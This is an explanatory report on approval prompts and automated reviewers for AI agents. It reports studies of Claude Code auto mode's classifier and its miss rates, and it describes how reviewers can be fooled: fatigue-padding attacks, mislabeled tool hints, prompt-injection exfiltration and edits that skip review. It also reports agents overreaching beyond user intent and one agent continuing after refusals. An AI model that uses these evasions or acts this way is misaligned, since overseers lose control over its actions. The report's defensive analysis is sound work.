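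Another rule is to **ask when confidence falls below a threshold**, but the right threshold depends on the action. Rearranging pqD > c shows that asking is worthwhile when p exceeds c/(qD). For the address edit, c/(qD) is about 23%, so the assistant should ask only if its confidence is below 77%. For the bulk deletion, it is 1 in 20,000, so the assistant should ask if its confidence is below 99.995%.

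The rule also requires the assistant to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the actions it is 95% confident in are right. Suppose an assistant reports 98% confidence in every refund but gets 10% of them wrong. With a 95% threshold, it never asks, and it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 refunds instead of the expected 20. Even perfect calibration may not be enough. If the assistant reports 98% confidence in every refund and is right 98% of the time, its confidence doesn't help identify the 20 that are wrong.

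In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found a similar problem with risk scores. He collected 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. To catch every dangerous action, the system had to send nearly all the safe ones to a reviewer too. Turan didn't test calibration, and scores may work better on ordinary actions, but a threshold is of little use if it fails on the actions that need a person's decision.

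The retailer can estimate p by having employees check a random sample of each type of action, rather than relying on the model's own confidence. The estimate holds only for the mix of requests in the sample, so a wave of fraudulent messages could quickly make it wrong.

The third rule is to **ask above a spending limit**. It is easy to state and enforce, and for refunds the amount is a reasonable guide to the loss. But many harmful actions cost nothing, so the limit misses them. For example, an incorrect address edit may send a £900 laptop to the wrong place.

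All three rules can fail when a job makes many small writes. Suppose an assistant edits 200 addresses in one job, and there is a 2% chance that a fault makes every edit wrong. Each wrong edit costs only £4.40 and can be reversed, so none would trigger a prompt, but the fault would cost 200 × £4.40 = £880 in total. Asking about each edit would cost £100 and prevent £8.80 of expected loss. Asking once about the whole job would cost perhaps 50p and prevent the same £8.80, because an employee who looks at a few edits can spot a fault that affects them all. If the mistakes were scattered at random, the employee would have to read every row. The harness therefore has to count related changes and ask about them as a group, instead of assessing each tool call separately.

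### Labels on tools

To apply any such rule, the harness needs information about what each tool does. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs called servers to offer tools to AI applications, called clients. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four labels, called hints, to a tool. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains them as follows.

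| Hint | Value if the server omits it | What it indicates | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | False | Whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified | Skip the prompt if true |
| destructiveHint | True | Whether a change can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | Show a warning if true |
| idempotentHint | False | Whether it is safe to repeat the same call | Retry after a failure if true |
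| openWorldHint | True | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

The default values are cautious, so a client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as capable of destroying data. But many servers omit the hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. The project released a new version of the standard on 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes it mainly as a change in how clients and servers exchange requests.

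A dishonest server can label a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. The standard therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. One answer is to let an untrusted hint add a prompt but never remove one, because a false warning only causes an unnecessary prompt, whereas a false reassurance could let the server delete the user's files. However, a malicious server could label everything as destructive until the user stopped reading the prompts.

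Hints can mislead even when developers set them honestly. The destructive hint distinguishes destroying from adding, and the Model Context Protocol blog advises servers to set it to false for tools that only add. A tool that sends an email or pays a refund overwrites nothing, so its developer could honestly label it non-destructive. If the retailer's client required approval only for destructive tools, the assistant could send emails and pay refunds without approval but would need it to correct a postcode. A post dated 13 March 2026, on what seems to be an unofficial copy of the Model Context Protocol blog, describes a proposed hint for whether a change is reversible. That hint would distinguish moving a file to the trash from erasing it, but it wouldn't indicate the size of the loss.

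The risk from a tool also depends on which other tools the agent has. The official blog cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, which lets an attacker steal the data through prompt injection. The retailer's assistant has all three, since it looks up orders, reads customers' messages and sends emails. A hint on the email tool alone can't show this combination. A client could track what the agent has read and require approval for emails after it has read something untrusted, but a customer-service assistant would then need approval for nearly every email.

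Tool labels are even less informative for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In their survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that a simple click can confirm a destructive operation. The label is "click" whether or not the action is destructive, so the harness has to examine what is on the screen.

The retailer should therefore classify every tool itself, including those from outside suppliers, and restrict credentials and network access in case a label is wrong. Classifying its five tools would perhaps take an afternoon. An individual user who connects a dozen servers to an agent probably won't classify their tools. According to the blog, most clients assume that a user who installs a server trusts it, and none display the hints in their approval prompts.

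### Why asking more can be less safe

If prompts cost only time, a cautious retailer could simply pay for more of them. But people tend to pay less attention as they answer more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. Turan built a model in which this makes additional prompts harmful. In his model, a reviewer who has answered n prompts catches a dangerous action with probability

q = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

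where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 prompts, 60% of dangerous actions after 45, and 20% from 65 onwards.

Turan applied this formula to his 125 scored actions. The system sent every action above a risk threshold to the reviewer and ran the rest automatically. A dangerous action could get through if its score was too low or if a tired reviewer missed it. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through.

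| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, sending everything for review was less safe than running some actions automatically. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by surrounding a malicious action with harmless ones. In a simulation with C = 25, a system that sent 88% of harmless actions for review let the malicious action through 40% of the time after the attacker had added 50 harmless ones. A system that sent 26% for review let no malicious actions through until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones. This result holds only if the malicious action reaches the reviewer, and a well-disguised one might not.

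This changes the cost of asking in the expected-loss rule. Suppose the reviewer has passed capacity and a bulk deletion with an expected loss of £400 will come up later in the day. In Turan's formula, each earlier prompt lowers the chance of catching a mistake in that deletion by 0.02, which adds 0.02 × £400 = £8 to the expected loss. A prompt about an address edit therefore costs £8.50 in total and prevents 4p of loss.

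Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the decline he assumed, not from observing people. He also assumed that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, so the absolute figures are probably too optimistic. The formula leaves out recovery after a break, so it may overstate fatigue for someone who answers prompts throughout a working day. It would take a study of real reviewers to find the point at which another prompt does more harm than good.

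The optimum of 64% to 72% shouldn't guide the retailer either. Turan labelled 83 of his 125 actions as dangerous, about 66%, far more than in ordinary work. If most actions are routine, the safest share to review is presumably much lower. The labels were also debatable. When he had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, the pragmatic one classified 87 actions as safe and the cautious one only 45. The retailer would have to settle such disagreements before measuring how often its assistant is wrong.

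### Approval rules in PegasusAI Studio

PegasusAI Studio, which lets scientists use coding agents on shared computers, mainly uses file location to limit how often agents ask for permission. According to Thareja and colleagues, agents may read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own project and data folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder and before submitting any job to the shared machines. They must ask before submitting a job even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

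Writing outside the project requires approval because an agent could otherwise change its own settings and so remove later approval prompts. The expected-loss rule supports this requirement if L includes the damage from every later action that would go unchecked. A rule based on the size of a change would allow a one-line edit to a settings file without approval.

The folder rule is easy to understand, but it permits harm inside the project. In most of the cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, the harm stayed there. For example, an agent could overwrite a scientist's only copy of some measurements in the data folder without asking. The rule therefore depends on good backups or snapshots of the project's folders.

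Thareja and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the default, it works under the rules above. At "autopilot", it never asks. They haven't moved any type of action to autopilot, because they want evidence that the agent can do it reliably without correction. To collect this evidence, Studio records what happens after each failed job, including whether a new attempt succeeds, and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. When they wrote the paper, they had no feedback to analyse, and most of the users were developers of the system or people who already knew its software. The case studies show that the prompts work technically, but they don't show whether the prompts are in the right places.

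### Relaxing approval as evidence accumulates

Bengio and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents in general. They argue that people can't approve every step as tasks get longer, and that users who see too many prompts start approving without reading. They conclude that autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". An agent should start with more approval requirements, which its developers relax as it proves reliable.

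People can still supervise a system when they relax its approval requirements. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They also describe intermediate arrangements, such as OpenAI's "watch mode", which requires a person to supervise its Operator agent while it works on a sensitive site such as an email account.

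The main objection is that a good record on routine actions is weak evidence about rare ones. An assistant may correctly edit 10,000 addresses and still mishandle its first bulk deletion. Keeping a separate record for each type of action solves part of this problem, but a record for rare actions takes a long time to build.

The expected-loss rule shows how long the assistant should keep asking before it acts alone. An assistant with error rate p gets n actions right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, if the errors are independent. The retailer can reasonably rule out any error rate for which this probability is below 5%. If a reviewer catches half the mistakes, the assistant can stop asking about address edits once the retailer has ruled out error rates above 23%, which takes 12 correct edits in a row. For bulk deletions, the retailer has to rule out rates above 1 in 20,000, which takes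 about 60,000 correct deletions in a row, or more than 1,100 years at one a week. Soft deletion reduces the number to about 3,300, which is still far too many.

Even a long record may not apply to the next action. A new version of the model can behave differently, and an attacker's message may be unlike anything in the record. The record may also omit some mistakes, since a customer who never receives a wrong refund notice has no reason to complain. The retailer could build a record faster by rehearsing bulk deletions on a copy of its database, but the copy would contain only the problems someone thought to include. The system can reasonably stop asking about address edits within days if the retailer keeps checking a sample, but the system should keep asking about bulk deletions or leave them to employees.

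## Do confirmation prompts and automated reviewers catch harmful actions?

A confirmation prompt prevents harm only if the person reading it rejects the harmful action. An automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions, can replace that person. Anthropic compared the two in its coding agent, Claude Code, whose automated reviewer is called auto mode.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

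Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one confirmation prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

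The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
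| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode stopped alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding an inattentive person behind an automated reviewer therefore stops very few additional commands.

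The testers also got worse as they answered more prompts. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which Turan's reviewer-capacity model only assumed. In that model, though, the reviewer catches everything at the start of the day, whereas these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing them fewer prompts would have helped somewhat, but it wouldn't have made them good reviewers. Part of the decline may also be a selection effect, since testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster and may be more likely to reach 50. Anthropic doesn't say that it placed the dangerous command at random.

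Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify making it the default. The testers had little to lose because the projects weren't theirs, and someone guarding their own production database would presumably read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know they're being evaluated, and a developer with a deadline might do worse. It's hard to say which effect is larger. The experiment also doesn't measure what a trained employee would catch if their whole job were checking refunds.

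The choice of commands probably favoured auto mode as well, because their text made the danger clear and auto mode judges mainly by text. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either reviewer rejected during the experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate from another source.

### What usage data show about attention

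Claude Code users approve 97% of confirmation prompts, according to Anthropic, but this rate doesn't show whether they read the prompts. If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. The experiment had to plant a command that everyone ought to reject in order to tell the two apart.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with what happens when Claude presents a plan for approval, which users reject 39% of the time. The gap reflects the kind of question as well as how much attention users pay, because a plan gives them more to disagree with. A user may prefer a different design, while few people have an opinion about a command that lists the files in a folder.

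Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched confirmation prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Without an automated reviewer, those sessions would realistically have no reviewer.

Experienced users are less likely to approve each action, but they interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of work steps that users interrupted rose with experience from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced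 users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, and it suggests that a user who auto-approves may still be watching. But the figures don't show why users interrupted. Some may have been adding a requirement they had forgotten, and others may have noticed a mistake after the damage was done. Interrupting would have helped little at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. The figures for users with 750 sessions also leave out anyone who quit earlier, which may include people whose agent destroyed something.

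Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the sessions for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Anthropic found harmful actions of production-level severity or worse that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more minor incidents in auto mode, its percentage of serious ones falls without any improvement in safety.

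### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version, which sorts each tool call into one of three tiers. The first tier runs immediately and contains tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost any command skip review.

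The second tier contains edits to files inside the project. They also run without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them through version control. The third tier contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere. These actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run. If the first stage flags an action, the same model receives the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. This saves time and money because the slower stage runs only on flagged actions.

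The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, and a classifier that received this claim might accept it. To guard against prompt injection, auto mode also removes the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of real overreach when it was also given the explanations and results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

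Removing this material prevents the classifier from catching some errors. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and it cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Similarly, a reviewer of this design for the retailer's assistant would receive the customer's refund request and a tool call for £400, but not the order showing that only £40 was due. It could confirm that the customer had asked for a refund, but it couldn't detect that the amount was wrong.

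When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts a person. A mistaken block therefore usually adds one more attempt rather than stopping the task.

### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on real and artificial actions.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
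|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees: benign actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through some of the harmful actions the first stage had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

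Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate on similar actions could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently and found that it missed 81% of unsafe actions. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to tidy up software branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's aim is always clear, but the request may leave the exact target, scope or risk unclear. In one request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where jobs for other tickets or other people have similar names. Fixed rules determine which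 targets the user has authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe.

| How the unsafe actions reached auto mode | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The unreviewed file edits account for a small part of the gap between the 17% and 81% miss rates. Without them, the classifier still missed 70.3%. Most of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidents in ordinary work, while AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier's lack of tool results hurts most there, because it can't look up facts such as who owns a job. Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't directly comparable and that theirs doesn't contradict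 Anthropic's.

The file edits, however, show a weakness in the tiers. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files instead, and auto mode exempts edits inside the project from review. The agent wasn't trying to evade the review. The benchmark somewhat exaggerates the problem because its simulated systems keep their records in the project folder. On a real computing cluster, editing a local list wouldn't cancel anyone's job. But some companies control servers through files in a project, and there such an edit can have the same effect as a command.

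Auto mode also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions its classifier reviewed, compared with 0.4% of benign actions in Anthropic's test. The agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no reviewer. These results come from one run per request with one model, and another model judged whether each action was safe. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

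Anthropic has since changed the classifier to receive some facts about the project, such as whether a code repository is public. Before a command that could discard a developer's uncommitted work, the classifier also receives that work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret for the second test, so the improvement doesn't come only from training on known attacks. These results don't show how the current version would do on AmPermBench, because handling ambiguous requests is a different problem from catching attacks.

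### Harm that the command doesn't show

A command's text can hide its effects, as Zhong and colleagues' example of a malicious component in a build showed. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a standard command that removes old build files and recompiles a program. A separate file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the same command can delete only build files in one project and the source code as well in another.

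The Caper system runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated working environment, runs the command there with the network off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and returns the reason for the rejection to the agent.

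Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, has 682 coding tasks in which an agent causes harm if it carries out a legitimate request carelessly. The second has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that contains a hidden delete or overwrite operation. Each of these is paired with a safe task that has the same command but a harmless tool.

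| System | SABER tasks harmed | Hidden-harm tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | None |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode prevented little of the hidden harm in Wu and colleagues' test, though it blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. They replaced the model behind auto mode's classifier with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so they didn't test the product as Anthropic ships it. The most useful comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and reviewing model. Letting that model see the effects of the agent's actions, as Caper does, reduced hidden harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

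Strict reviewing is a poor substitute for knowing a command's effects. When Wu and colleagues withheld the effects report from Caper's reviewing model, harm was 17.6%, and the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the model had to predict the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but it blocked the same share of safe twins. With observed effects, it blocked 1.0% of them. Running the command first mainly helped the reviewer allow harmless work with some confidence.

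The same researchers designed Caper and the hidden-harm benchmark. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how Caper works. A malicious tool could behave well during the trial run and do its damage later. Caper also can't test actions that take effect outside the isolated environment. The retailer could run a bulk address edit on a copy of its database and review the result, but it can't issue a refund or send an email as a test.

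### When users write the rules

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set permissions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and its aftermath. Eleven were necessary for the user's stated goals. The other seven went beyond those goals and included reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

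One group approved or rejected every action. The second saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed. The third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
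| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead under standing rules, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran automatically. Fatigue doesn't explain the approvals, since people with standing rules answered fewer prompts than people who approved everything. Yan can't say what caused them. Setting rules may have made participants feel protected, although they didn't report more control than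 the other groups.

The comparison with automated review needs care because people made every decision to block an action in that group. The model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time. If the model had blocked all ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed.

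Some of these approvals were reasonable. About 88% of the people asked to approve every action let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many users would welcome. Other approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted what participants had said, before the simulated day, that they would want in similar cases. "Ask" rules sent 56 overreaching actions to people who had earlier answered "never", and those people approved 24 of them. The money and messages were imaginary, and people may take more care with their own.

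When participants saw every action, they rejected about 60% of the overreaching ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The results are compatible because the tasks differed. Yan's participants read 18 plain-language descriptions of actions, 7 of which were overreaching, while Anthropic's testers were looking for one bad command among many technical ones. A retailer's employee is closer to Yan's participants if the prompts are as clear as "Refund £400 to a customer who paid £40" and there aren't hundreds of them.

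### Auto mode as the default, and a rival product

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's own settings files can't turn auto mode on, which protects developers, who often open projects written by strangers. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. People who have never written a program will then rely on auto mode's automated reviewer, whose published tests mostly concern code.

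OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable reviewer called Auto-review. According to Wu and colleagues, Codex works in an isolated workspace by default, and Auto-review checks only its requests to go beyond that workspace. Most of the harm in their benchmarks happens inside the workspace and would not reach the reviewer, so they didn't include Codex.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. The company tried 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each on the versions available in July. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But with all safeguards off, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, compared with 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no attacks to stop, and its perfect score is mainly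 evidence about the Claude models. Auto-review stopped more attacks because far more would have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. OpenAI has released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

Willison (2026), who has long warned about prompt injection, wrote that he would love to believe it was solved for Claude Code's users but wanted more independent confirmation. His request is fair because Anthropic paid for the test, and 72 attacks can't represent everything an attacker might try.

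### The case for each approach

The best argument for human approval is that someone must have the authority to decide and must answer for the decision. An employee who approves a £400 refund may know that a manager promised it by phone. If the refund was a mistake, the retailer can ask the employee why they approved it and can discipline them, which it can't do to a classifier.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that people approve actions without reading them, but blame the way companies design the job. People who supervise an automated system tend to accept its suggestions, and they gradually lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. Agents make supervision harder by producing more material than anyone can follow. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make users pause at the points that matter, and employers to train reviewers,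 rotate them and give them enough practice to keep their skills. Their position paper gives reasons to expect that better conditions would help, but doesn't measure how much. Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested reviewers under such conditions.

Fatigue does not weaken automated review over hundreds of commands, and the classifier can work overnight when no employee is available. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about two thousand units of the company's computing system, a request that a tired engineer might well have approved. However, the classifier probably repeats its errors more than a person does. A disguised command that gets past it once is likely to do so again, whereas an employee who misses one bad refund may catch the next. An attacker can also practise until a command gets through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes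 changes to production systems.

The third approach is to let the agent act and then review the result. A missing source file is much easier to notice in a list of changes than in the command that deleted it, and the user answers one question at the end of a task instead of fifty along the way. This approach works only if a capable reviewer checks the changes before they become final. YoloFS showed Wu and colleagues' agent what each command had done, and the agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks. Of the other 36 tasks, 33 ended in harm. A user could still have discarded those staged changes, but only after reading the summary carefully. YoloFS also did slightly worse on SABER than no approval at all, because some of those tasks involved credentials that had already left the system. Reviewing results therefore suits edits to an address but not emails containing private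 data.

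## What should users be told before and after a change?

Someone who asks the retailer's read-only assistant for the returns deadline mainly wants to know where the answer came from and how certain it is. A link to the returns policy and a note that sale items may differ would cover both. When an assistant is about to change a person's data, that person wants to know exactly what will change, whose records it affects, who authorised it, and whether anyone can undo it, how, and until when.

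A preview describes the action before it runs, while a person can still stop it. Afterwards, a change receipt drawn from the audit log shows what changed and how to undo it. Anyone who disputes the change needs a fuller account of how it happened.

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

In 31 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had approved or been shown a prompt that gave a command but not its effect. In their example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it, and searched it for the old and new words. The prompt could simply have shown that "hello" would change to "replaced" on a single line. One of the answers offered to the user also turned off future prompts for that editing command, which can edit other files too.

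Short commands such as "make clean && make" can be just as opaque. The review screen in YoloFS lists effects instead. For example, after a malicious script has run, the screen shows that the script added an attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine and deleted an audit log.

In 80 of the 290 reports, better wording would not have prevented the harm, because users had turned on automatic approval and would not have seen a prompt.

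### Two previews of a bulk deletion

Suppose an employee asks the retailer's assistant to "delete the accounts nobody uses". The retailer uses soft deletion and keeps deleted accounts for 30 days. A poor prompt would show only the command:

> Allow the assistant to run this command?
>
> `accounts delete --last-login-before 2023-05-06 --yes`

The employee can't tell from this how many accounts will go, whether any of them matter, or whether anyone can bring them back. A better prompt would be:

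> Delete 1,240 customer accounts? You asked the assistant to "delete the accounts nobody uses", and it selected accounts with no sign-in since 6 May 2023. Supervisors may approve this under rule 19. You may want to check 35 of these accounts first, because 31 hold store credit (£1,865 in total) and another 4 have an order on its way. You can restore any account until 5 June 2026, after which the retailer erases it permanently. The payment company erases the customers' saved cards immediately, and you can't undo that. You can delete all 1,240 accounts, leave out the 35 and delete 1,205, see the full list, or cancel.

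The employee's words appear beside the assistant's interpretation, so a mismatch is easy to notice. The four open orders are a clue that something is wrong, since an account with an order on its way is still in use. The prompt also separates what staff can reverse from what they can't, since "Reversible for 30 days" would have been true of the accounts but not of the cards.

The harness should get the figures by querying the database, because the agent could miscount. It should also save the list of 1,240 account numbers with the approval and delete only accounts on that list. Otherwise the agent could run a slightly different search after the employee approves the deletion and delete accounts that were not on the list.

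### What people look for in a prompt

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they respond to agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the permission questions. About 48% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Many look at one part of the request, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%), so the main effect of the action has to appear in the request's first line.

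Respondents said they look harder at an agent's request when it involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges (77%), or when it is unexpected (64%). They were more willing to agree when the request had a clear boundary (81%) and less willing when it didn't fit the task (67%). Recoverability also mattered. One interviewee relied on backups and version control in case a deletion went wrong. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that prompts show whether the action is reversible and how to reverse it, with stronger warnings when it isn't.

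The survey didn't test such a prompt. Its figures are self-reports from volunteers, and the poor rejection rates among Anthropic's testers suggest that people may overestimate how carefully they read. The survey is therefore better evidence of what information practitioners want than of what they do with it. Retail staff may want different information.

The interviews also showed that "cancel" can be ambiguous. After one practitioner refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether this went against the refusal. Similarly, if the employee cancels the bulk deletion, the assistant might start deleting the same accounts one at a time, which the retailer may allow without a prompt. The bulk deletion prompt should let the employee choose between "not this way" and "don't delete these accounts", and the harness should enforce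 the choice.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A preview of one action can be accurate and still omit what makes the action harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the email tool and the recipient, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer remembers where the file's contents came from.

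The same thing could happen at the retailer if someone in a chat changes the email address on an account and, eight minutes later, asks for a copy of past orders. The assistant may do both. The problem is hard to miss if the preview says "Send 14 past orders to an email address that this chat added eight minutes ago", but not if it says "Email order history to the address on file", which leaves out the recent change.

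Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen to show such consequences. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and the combined effect of this action and earlier ones, and it links each statement to the recorded events behind it. A separate program tracks which files came from which, so the screen doesn't depend on the agent's description. The screen doesn't label the action as a violation, so the reviewer has to compare it with the restriction.

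They tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

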